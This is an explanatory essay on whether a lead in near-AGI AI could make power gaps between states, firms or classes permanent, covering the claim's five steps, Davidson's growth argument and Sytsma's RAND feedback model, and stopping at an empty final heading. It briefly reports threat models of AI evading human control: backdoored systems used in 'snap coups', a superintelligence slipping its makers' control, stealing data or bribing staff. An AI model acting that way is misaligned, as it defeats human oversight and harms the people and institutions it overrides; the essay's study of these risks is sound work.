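# Would AI Near the Level of AGI Make Power Differences Permanent, and When?

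## What exactly is the claim, and what would "permanent" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Many people in governments, companies and universities believe that whoever leads when AI comes close to AGI could stay ahead for good. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

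The competition depends on compute, the chips and computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. Once training ends, many copies of the model can run at the same time. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, estimates in the Aspen Strategy Group's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that this could amount to hundreds of thousands of automated workers. If those workers do AI research, they may build better AI, which then does better research. Rapid progress of this kind is called an intelligence explosion, and much of the argument about lasting leads depends on whether one happens.

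Writers define AGI differently. For Rendall and colleagues, it must perform most cognitive tasks as well as the most competent humans. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require that level in every cognitive field. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a perfect substitute for human labour. The definition affects when AGI would be said to arrive. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave even odds to AI outperforming people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated dates have quickly moved earlier since then, and a few researchers maintain that AGI is already here, which would mean that the period the claim is about has begun.

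### Five steps

Advocates and critics tend to state the claim as if it were a single prediction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reconstruct the case for racing to criticise it, put most of the claim into one assumption: an actor that controls AGI while its competitors do not can take control of them. That assumption contains several predictions, which are easier to judge separately.

1. Some actor gets ahead of its rivals as AI approaches AGI.
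2. The lead grows, or at least holds, instead of eroding as rivals copy, hire, buy and steal.
3. The leader turns the lead into economic or military dominance.
4. Rivals fail to stop this, whether by bargaining, sabotage or war.
5. The dominant actor keeps its position.

The claim requires all five steps. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a person can find every step likely and still think the conclusion improbable. But a fast intelligence explosion would widen the lead, make it easier to convert into weapons, and leave rivals less time to react, so someone who expects one should raise several of the five probabilities together.

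The fullest published statement of the chain comes from people who fear it, at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts the public statements of experts and company leaders into three schools. The "dominance doctrine" holds that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Under the "extinction doctrine", humanity loses control of superintelligence and either dies out or never regains its power. The "replacement doctrine" is a looser group of views in which AI takes over much human work but leaves the existing order of states and markets in place.

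According to the dominance doctrine, a lead in AI becomes durable in three steps. First, AI systems come to do most or all AI research, so progress no longer waits for human researchers. Even shortages of chips or energy may ease as AI designs better hardware. Each actor's best AI then sets its pace of progress, so any gap "could only grow over time". Second, the leader uses its systems to develop weapons and defences, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile shields that undo nuclear deterrence, large drone swarms, and factories that run themselves. Third, it stops all other AI programmes by threat or by force. On this account, the third step makes the advantage permanent, because a superior model alone would leave rivals free to keep trying.

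This composite claim is stronger than most of the statements behind it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive. Anthropic went further in a pitch deck, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. The phrase "could only grow" also assumes that a follower's progress depends only on its own AI, which Amadori and colleagues do not defend. If followers can learn from the leader's models, the gap can shrink even while AI does all the research.

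"Holding a lead" is also ambiguous, because a lead can stay the same in time while growing in capability. If a follower stays exactly six months behind and capability, on some agreed scale, doubles once a year, the leader's systems are always about 1.4 times as capable. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month, the same six months become a 64-fold gap. A lead of months could then separate roughly human-level AI from something far more capable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a big enough gap might be decisive, but doubt that any single advance in capability would be. A leader might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, contains much the same point: the United States would not gain supremacy by reaching superintelligence a week before China, and a China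 that stayed nearly as capable would probably not lose its standing as a great power. Both sides of the dispute therefore agree that the size of the gap matters, but disagree about how wide it will get.

### Whose lead over whom?

Most writing on the subject has the United States and China in mind. The five steps can come out differently for other pairs.

Between two nuclear-armed powers with strong AI industries, the hard parts of making a power difference permanent are keeping the lead and overcoming the other side's resistance. A country with no frontier developer is already behind, and theft would help it less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that stealing a model restores the balance only if the thief has the skill to run it and improve it. China might have that skill, while a small state would not. A country's position could also depend partly on its allies. In *Policy on the AI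 Exponential*, Amodei proposes that democracies share chips within a coalition and deny them to adversaries, so it would matter whether a country was in the coalition or counted as an adversary.

Companies face another obstacle, because a firm that outclassed every other firm would still answer to a government with police and an army. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group, that an economically dominant company would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to take the world's resources. Amodei is more worried about companies and cites the East India Company, which acquired some of the powers of a state.

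A faction inside a government or a laboratory would not need its country to be ahead in AI to seize power. Amadori and colleagues describe "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system, perhaps through a backdoor that one engineer inserted, overrides the lawful authorities. Courts, legislatures and colleagues would have to resist such a coup.

The relation between owners and workers may be the oddest case, since the power difference could become permanent without anyone winning a race. Amadori and colleagues report an argument by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, "the intelligence curse", which starts from oil-rich states. Rulers of these states can draw wealth from the ground, so they have little reason to educate or please the population. If owners of capital could rent AI workers for every job, whole economies might come to resemble those states, and ordinary people would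 lose the leverage their labour gives them. The spread of AI helps lagging countries catch up, but it would do little for human workers and could even hurt them. A person can therefore reject the claim that AI would make power differences permanent between the United States and China, but accept it for shareholders and employees. Amadori and colleagues classify the intelligence curse under the replacement doctrine, whose adherents expect no country to conquer the rest.

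### A head start, a decisive advantage and a singleton

The most extreme kind of lead is called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he defined it as "a level of technological and other advantages" that would enable an actor to achieve "complete world domination". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that people who favour racing seldom use the term. Amodei has instead written of "robust military superiority", and Aschenbrenner, in the section of Situational Awareness titled *The Free World Must Prevail*, of a decisive economic and military advantage. Both phrases could describe something well short of world domination.

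A decisive strategic advantage is a capacity that an actor might use to build a singleton. Bostrom uses this concept in the 2014 book and had defined it in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. It can form without conquest, for instance if a catastrophe persuades states to unite. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton.

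A first-mover advantage is much weaker. Sytsma defines it as "an initial, time-limited lead in AI capability, deployment, or infrastructure", and uses the term decisive economic advantage only for a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower cannot restore the balance.

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 shows how much these ideas can differ. The United States clearly had a first-mover advantage, but participants in the 2014 reading group disagreed about whether it had a decisive strategic one. One thought it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while quickly building more bombs. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942. Katja Grace, who ran the group, added that even if the country could have dominated this way,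 no small group within it could easily have done so. The United States did not try, and no singleton formed. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives a reason for caution about such cases: domination may be much harder than destruction, because the winner may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

### Three senses of "permanent"

In the weakest sense, a gap is permanent if it outlasts any policy horizon, as a lead of fifty years would. Sytsma uses this sense when he writes that a follower cannot restore the balance "on relevant strategic timescales". Economic models and the history of earlier technologies can provide evidence about whether a gap would last that long, and many past gaps in wealth and arms would have counted as permanent in this sense.

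"Permanent" can also mean that the gap lasts until the leader chooses to end it. The follower can no longer close the gap by its own efforts, but the leader could share its technology, accept limits on its own power or admit the follower to a common government. In Aschenbrenner's preferred outcome, once an American victory is certain, the United States offers China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for an agreement against proliferation. China would become richer but would still depend on the goodwill of American leaders, including leaders two generations from now whom nobody can yet identify.

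In its strongest sense, "permanent" means "for as long as civilisation lasts", an extreme case of lock-in. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that a singleton, a world order with one supreme power, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent challenges from within. He also listed what limits the damage when a single state goes bad today. Other states overtake or invade it, its people emigrate, foreign ideas filter in, and the example of happier societies inspires reform or revolt. A singleton would face none of these checks unless it deliberately preserved some variety within itself.

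Writers switch between these senses, sometimes within a passage. In an earlier essay that Amadori and colleagues quote, Amodei hoped that democracies could turn superior AI into a "durable advantage" and perhaps an "eternal 1991". A durable advantage might last a generation, but an eternal one would have to survive every future election, succession, invention and disaster. Evidence that an advantage would be durable is therefore not enough to show that it would be eternal.

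A gap between states may also last after the people who created it lose power. If a faction used a dominant state's AI to overthrow the government that won the race, foreign rivals would still be as far behind as before.

### Who doubts the claim, and where

Amodei is the most prominent person now making the claim, or at least its first three steps. He expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power, and compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He reasons that a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses could assign 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to drone manufacture, 10 million to weapons research and so on. He is more guarded about permanence, calling AI-driven repression "potentially permanent". Politicians who use slogans about winning commit themselves to even less, since a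 country can want to lead in a technology without believing the lead will last.

Some sceptics have argued that AGI is too far off for anyone to be in the lead. Amadori and colleagues quote Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as expecting it to take "years, if not decades", and the AI researcher Andrew Ng as expecting "many decades". This objection looks weaker now, since by 2026, as Amodei notes, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, raises a different objection. He finds no good evidence that China is racing to AGI, and sees the existing race as one among mostly American companies. Yet he considers it plausible that AI will at some stage let the leader consolidate its position indefinitely.

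The assumption that the lead would last draws the most criticism. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls it the "durable lead assumption" and objects that recent AI advantages have eroded quickly, mainly because computation has become more efficient. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models, and that rivals can train on a leading model's outputs (distillation). These observations concern AI before any intelligence explosion, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that better security or runaway gains in software could make a lead more durable.

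Other critics would accept that one actor could gain a lead but question how much of an advantage it would bring. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Christiano, whose doubt was about speed, agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could give a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

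The critics are unsure whether rivals would let it happen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states facing subjection to turn to sabotage or even missile strikes on data centres. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either nuclear superpower going to war over what looks like harmless research, though they think one might risk war if the other's AI were visibly in an intelligence explosion.

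Some critics of the last step accept nearly everything before it. Adherents of the extinction doctrine agree with Aschenbrenner about how powerful superintelligence will be, but deny that its makers will control it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the faster AI improves itself, the larger the gap between the leader and its rivals, and the greater the chance that the leader loses control of the systems that put it ahead. Rendall and colleagues note that the AI itself might then end up at the top of the international hierarchy, with the winning state somewhere below it.

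## Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?

A country could in principle dominate the world without threatening anyone, by growing until every other economy was tiny compared with its own. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI could do this, but only with a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology. He leaves war and sabotage out of his analysis, and he uses "AGI" more broadly than most writers, to mean AI and robots that can do physical as well as cognitive work.

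### Why the larger economy would pull away

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay fixed, so if American output is eight times British output today, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Countries can use their output to build more machines, but they cannot quickly add more people, so the supply of workers and researchers limits growth.

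AGI would remove that limit. A country could spend its output on AI and robots, which would do the work of extra people and produce more output, which could pay for still more AI and robots. Davidson expects this loop, combined with the feedback loops that economies already have, to make growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. In his simplest model, which leaves out trade and copying, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Output at time t is then:

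Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. If two economies start at 1 and 0.8, the larger is 1.25 times the size of the smaller. When kt reaches 0.9, the larger has grown to 10 and the smaller to about 2.9, a ratio of 3.5. When kt reaches 0.99, they have grown to 100 and about 3.8, a ratio of 26. By then the smaller economy is almost five times its starting size but produces less than 4% of the combined total.

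The formula gives infinite output when kt reaches 1, so it can describe growth only up to some physical limit. The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, but later. If the larger economy starts out growing at 3% a year, the delay is about eight years, so the smaller economy catches up about eight years after the larger one reaches the limit and stops growing.

Growth would also have to become very fast for a modest lead to become overwhelming. Davidson considers a leader whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's. At today's growth of about 3% a year, that puts it 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

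### Would growth speed up that much?

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly. However, some low forecasts are not about AGI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a report by the White House Council of Economic Advisers on whether AI could separate nations as the Industrial Revolution did, collects estimates of how much AI will add to GDP. They range from about 1% to 45%, mostly over ten years, and nearly all assume that AI can only partly replace human labour. The exception is a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines can do every human task and the economy grows by at least 45% a year. The Council treats AGI as outside the report's scope.

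The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is harder for Davidson to dismiss. Between October 2025 and February 2026 it surveyed 69 economists about a scenario for 2030 in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. That is close to what Davidson means by AGI. The economists gave the scenario a 14% chance. Even if it came true, their median forecast was growth of 3.5% a year, with an 80% range of 1.0% to 7.0% for 2050. Some pointed out that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, which none has done.

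Many of these doubts are about bottlenecks. The economist Benjamin Jones, reviewing a 2021 report by Davidson in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, describes an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Corn became cheap, and farming shrank from about half of American GDP to a couple of percent. Whatever an economy gets good at tends to shrink as a share of spending, while slower activities take up a growing share. Self-driving cars, for example, would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not make trips across town any faster.

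Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much such "weak links" limit output. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set σ at 0.3 and assume that cognitive labour accounts for a third of GDP. Infinitely productive automation of all cognitive labour would then raise output by only 18%. With 95% of all tasks automated, output would be about 3.6 times as high, but growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5%.

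The result is sensitive to σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Benjamin Jones calculated that infinitely productive AI in half of all tasks would raise income by 50%. Davidson replied that output would quadruple if σ were two thirds, which he considered a standard value. Both figures come from models rather than from data on an economy with AGI.

Jones and Tonetti's model allows for explosive growth. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

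Economists who take explosive growth more seriously also think it depends on how far automation spreads. According to Trammell and Korinek, growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including building more machines, but automating research might not be enough by itself. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy with fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors. It reached a singularity, the point where modelled output becomes infinite, within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as automation advanced fast enough, a condition Jones and Tonetti doubt will be met.

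In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, another RAND report, Sytsma (2025) ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, drawing uncertain assumptions at random. Growth averaged 2.0% a year in "Tool World", where AI only assists people. It averaged 5.8%, with a median of 4.6%, in "Agent World", where AI can replace workers and researchers and copy itself. The Agent World economy ended up about 3.6 times as large on average, and in some runs it was larger by several orders of magnitude.

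The gains in Sytsma's simulations came mostly in the last stage of automation. Growth barely improved where AI systems made up less than a quarter of all researchers, but where they made up at least 90%, growth by 2045 was at least 25 percentage points higher than in Tool World. The results depended most on how many AI workers a unit of compute can support, an assumption for which Sytsma had no direct evidence. His extreme runs are therefore weak evidence of how likely a growth explosion is, though they show that ordinary growth models allow one.

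To apply Davidson's argument to these growth rates, suppose one economy is 1.5 times as large as another, and both start out growing at 2% a year and then follow the same accelerating path. The smaller one stays about 20 years behind, so the eventual ratio of their sizes depends on how much an economy grows in that time.

| Source of the growth rate | Growth per year | Eventual size ratio, starting from 1.5 |
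|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern, 2075 | 2.5% | 1.7 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 2.0 |
| Sytsma, Agent World average | 5.8% | 3.2 |
| Sytsma, AI makes up at least 90% of researchers, 2045 | about 27% | about 130 |
| Hanson, machines do every task | 45% | about 2,000 |

If most economists' expectations are right, the larger country would gain ground without leaving the smaller one powerless. It would completely outgrow the smaller country only if AI and robots took over nearly all work, including the physical work that many definitions of AGI leave out.

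The same obstacles could still widen the economic gaps between countries if they held some back more than others. Benjamin Jones expects pilots, doctors, lawyers and owners of outdated equipment to resist automation, as people threatened by new technology often have. Davidson replied that if even one region allowed automation, that region would grow explosively, and the others would have to follow or see it dominate world output. Political resistance could therefore slow world growth and widen the gaps between countries. Sytsma's simulations cover a single economy, so they cannot show how wide those gaps would get or, as he notes, whether a lagging country would catch up by importing technology or fall behind permanently.

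### More than half of world output

The simple model also ignores trade. Two countries that trade extensively grow more like one large economy than like two small ones. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If everyone else formed a trading bloc without it, the bloc would be three times as large and would outgrow the United States. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output at the start to outgrow the rest. It could then refuse to trade and still come out ahead, so it could hold out for terms that preserved its lead.

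According to Davidson, Britain's output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's between 1500 and 1900. The same relative gain would lift the United States to about 70% of world output, or China to about two thirds. The United States and its allies may already produce a majority of world output. Davidson counts 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for the United Kingdom, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia.

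That comes to 50.5%, so losing Canada alone would end the majority, although the list omits some allies, such as South Korea. Losing the European Union, whose share the Council of Economic Advisers puts at 14%, down from 27% in 1980, would also end it. The Council describes an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, Pax Silica, whose members include Japan and Qatar, but this partnership is far from being a bloc that trades only with itself.

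A bloc that outgrew the rest would also set a precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anybody.

Davidson has several answers. The members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises never to split. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold them together. And if a single country outgrew the world, its government could stop half of its economy from breaking away. He finds the last two answers the most convincing, but the one about government doesn't apply to a coalition of countries. By his figures, the United States would make up almost half of the Western bloc from the start, and a lead in AI would soon take it past half.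 European governments would have to trust that shared values would stop the United States from going on to outgrow them too.

Even a country with most of the world's output would depend on foreign suppliers. No country can make advanced chips alone. To do so, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building the machines that print them. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of what remained, and if economies were doubling every year or even every week, it would soon make up the loss. He thinks it more plausible that the leader would separate gradually, without its output ever falling.

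Davidson's example assumes that the slump is equally deep everywhere, but a leader that relied on one foreign machine could suffer more than the country that made it. In the comments on his essay, Davidson argued that ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, would have a strong bargaining position, since it could turn down a poor offer, wait six months and deal with whoever was second in AI. One of the creators of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied that a superintelligent system could steal the company's data, bribe its staff or buy from its suppliers. Davidson doubted that theft would get far, because such firms keep their secrets on machines with no internet connection and in people's heads. He expected that trying to do without ASML would set a leader back many months.

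### Why copying could keep rivals close

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection to one country outgrowing the rest is that followers can copy technology the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance improved with more computation. Rivals can also train on the outputs of any model they can pay to use, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy. These ways of learning don't establish how quickly followers catch up in practice.

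When an American firm sells a new technology abroad, both the firm and the buyer gain. The buyer's country also learns something about how to make the technology, and the seller has no reason to count that against the sale. For the United States to outgrow the world, its government would have to block many of these sales, which would hurt American companies and make the country poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks this would offend many Americans, especially if it meant shutting out other democracies. He can more easily imagine it after a coup, or if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on chips to keep AGI from authoritarian countries.

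Copying would be even harder to prevent if the new technology were made in foreign factories. After AGI, the United States would have abundant cognitive labour, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials would still be elsewhere. American AI would be most valuable when combined with them. Davidson describes German workers following instructions from American AI to build better robots with existing German machines. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit. The first robots would then build more robots in Germany, so each generation would start out spread across the world. If the United States banned the trade, American companies would lose revenue and might lose the customers to Chinese AI.

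In the comments, the *AI 2027* author replied that people learn from rivals at human speed. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, a foreign engineer would still need months to work out how a new product had been made, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks would stop too, because no human would know the important secrets. Davidson saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying. But he was imagining followers with strong AI of their own, while the *AI 2027* author assumed that only the leader had superintelligence.

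Davidson then conceded that in an intelligence explosion like the one in *AI 2027*, Germany might be unable to keep up using Chinese AI that was six months behind. He estimated that a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. But he expected software progress to reach limits eventually, after which followers would have about equally good AI. They could still catch up if the build-out of robots and factories was going to continue for years.

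The disagreement had narrowed to how quickly physical capital can multiply. A country with a quarter of the world's physical capital needs about 1.6 doublings to match the rest of the world, even if the rest of the world doesn't grow. At one doubling a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, that takes 19 months. At one doubling every three months, it takes about five months, less than a six-month lead. The commenter thought such speeds were possible and argued that even China, or perhaps Israel, could outgrow the world with a six-month lead. He conceded that his first Israeli example failed, because the United States would have so much more compute that it would soon catch up.

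He was also unimpressed by the example of the German factories, because European colonisers built factories, mines and railways on African, American and Indian soil, and the people who lived there did not end up in control. Davidson found the comparison "chilling", but pointed out that Germany could tax what its factories produced. That would work only if Germany still had a government able to enforce the tax.

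### Making the lead last by claiming space

Davidson's other route is to capture resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more resources than everyone on Earth combined. Whether this could create dominance depends on how countries divide the resources. If a country with 60% of world output claimed 60% of the solar system, its share would not change. Its share would grow only if arriving first let a country claim more than in proportion to its size, which Davidson considers plausible but does not try to settle.

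Space resources could preserve one country's dominance even if countries claimed them strictly in proportion to the size of their economies. Suppose that fast growth has carried the United States to 90% of world output. Once it reaches the limits of technology, other countries can catch up by copying what it has developed. But if the United States claims 90% of the solar system before they do, it keeps nine times as much energy and material as everyone else combined, even after their technology matches its own. Other countries would have strong reason to object before that happened, unless the United States could credibly promise to respect their sovereignty.

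The law and the engineering are both unsettled. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nations from claiming territory in space but leaves much unclear about mining and other uses. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, observes that the first to reach strategic places on the Moon or in orbit can gain influence over later access to resources and their use. Influence over a lunar site would be worth much less than most of the sun's output. In the comments on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the EA Forum, one reader thought that whoever first began a Dyson swarm, a vast array of solar collectors around the sun, would have a high chance of a decisive strategic advantage. Another gave radiation and the difficulty of sending power and data between planets as reasons to doubt that one actor could dominate space permanently. A further comment suggested that economic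 growth on Earth alone might give someone a decisive advantage before space mattered.

Economic dominance might also not give a country power over other states. A commenter from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted on Davidson's essay that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. The United States still cannot dictate to either country, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that his essay had overlooked this, but replied that a country so far ahead economically would also gain a huge technological lead and might eventually be able to disable its rivals' nuclear forces.

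## When does a temporary lead begin to feed itself?

A lead in AI can bring in income and experience that help the leader get further ahead, while rivals catch up by copying its technology. The gap widens if the first process is faster than the second. Davidson's argument relied on one feedback loop, in which a larger economy grows faster. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* models several loops at once.

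A lead counts as a decisive economic advantage if economic feedback is widening it, regardless of its size. A country that is slightly ahead might therefore have such an advantage, while a country that is far ahead doesn't if its lead is shrinking. The term refers to a capacity for dominance and doesn't imply that the leader wants to dominate anyone or could do so by force.

### Two blocs and four gaps

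The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, which could be alliances or single countries. Each makes one kind of good using capital, human workers and AI that can replace those workers completely. One unit of AI does between one and 16 times as much work as a person. Sytsma gets the upper figure by assuming that AI works about four times as many hours as a person and is up to four times as efficient.

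The model follows the gaps between the blocs in four things:

- Technology (T) is how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI.
- Deployment (D) is how much work AI does across the economy.
- Hardware (H) is the physical capacity to run AI.
- Capital (K) is everything else that firms invest in, such as buildings and ordinary machines.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. When hardware is plentiful, the gap in income per person, Y, is:

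Y = 0.3K + 0.7(T + D)

The 0.3 is capital's usual share of income. Three equations then give the yearly change in the first three gaps:

Change in T = φ + aT + βD*

Change in D = ξ + ρT + bD − τ(D − H)⁺

Change in H = ψ + μY + cH

D* is the deployment gap that the hardware can support, which is D or H, whichever is smaller. The term with τ applies only when D is larger than H, meaning that the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware lead allows. (Sytsma writes a, b and c as λ with different subscripts.)

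| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| a | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| b | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| c | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much deploying AI improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
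| μ | How much higher income speeds up hardware growth | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |

When a is negative, the technology gap tends to close as the follower copies and hires, while a positive a means that the leader's better technology helps it improve even faster. The head start fades after 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, so any widening of the gap long after that comes from feedback.

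If capital adjusts quickly, firms soon acquire all the machines that their higher productivity justifies, and both K and the income gap equal T + D. If it adjusts slowly, K moves towards Y by 7% to 12% of the difference each year. Slow adjustment delays the growth of an income gap, but when hardware is plentiful it cannot prevent that growth, because K has no effect on T or D.

### The test for a widening gap

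Suppose that the head start has faded and hardware is plentiful. The first two equations become:

Change in T = aT + βD

Change in D = ρT + bD

Now suppose both gaps grow at the same rate, g. Each gap's yearly change is then g times its size, so (g − a)T = βD and (g − b)D = ρT. Multiplying these together and cancelling T and D gives:

(g − a)(g − b) = βρ

This is a quadratic equation, g² − (a + b)g + (ab − βρ) = 0. Its two solutions add up to a + b and multiply to ab − βρ. If either solution is positive, that growth eventually swamps everything else, so the lead fades only if both are negative. Two negative numbers have a negative sum and a positive product, which gives the test:

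a + b < 0 and ab > βρ

The two gaps must tend to close by themselves, strongly enough to overcome the loop in which deployment improves technology and better technology increases deployment.

In Sytsma's "scaling wall" scenario, a lead easily meets both conditions for fading. Advantages fade fast (a and b are both −0.25) and feedback is weak (β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1), so a + b is −0.5, which is below zero, and ab is 0.0625, which is greater than βρ at 0.005. Even the slower-fading part of the gap halves about every four years.

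In the "development flywheel" scenario, advantages fade almost as fast, with a and b at −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. Although a + b is still negative, at −0.4, the lead grows because βρ (0.81) is greater than ab (0.04). The positive solution is g = 0.7, which doubles the gap about once a year. Since the gap is a logarithm, doubling it squares the ratio. A twofold lead would become fourfold after one year, 16-fold after two and 256-fold after three, as long as the hardware lasted.

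### Three routes to a lasting lead

A lead can switch from fading to growing in three ways. The first is an intelligence explosion, which in this model means that a is positive. Since b is always negative in the simulations, ab is then negative, which violates the second condition for fading, however weak the other feedbacks are.

The flywheel can work without such an explosion. When firms use AI widely, what they learn improves the technology, which leads more firms to adopt it. This can widen the lead even while the follower is copying the leader's technology.

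The third route, hardware reinvestment, begins when the leader runs short of hardware. The shortage limits how much AI the leader can deploy, but it also gives an advantage to whoever can afford more hardware. The leader can spend its higher income on more chips and data centres, run more AI on them, and use that AI to improve its technology and raise its income again. If the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and it put 10% of that income into hardware, then by Sytsma's calculation it would spend as much on hardware in one year as the follower produced in ten.

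When hardware is short and capital adjusts quickly, the same reasoning shows that the lead fades only if a + c + μ is negative and a(c + μ) is greater than βμ. In the flywheel scenario, c is −0.2 and μ is 0.1, so a(c + μ) is 0.02 and βμ is 0.09. The second condition fails, so the lead still grows, but the logarithmic gap takes about four and a half years to double instead of one year.

Scarce hardware can also stop a lead from growing. In Sytsma's "stable gap" scenario, a, b and c are all −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. The gap would double about every five years with plentiful hardware, but would take about 32 years to halve if hardware were scarce. A government looking ahead one or two decades might find such a slow decline hard to tell apart from a permanent lead.

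### What happened in the simulations

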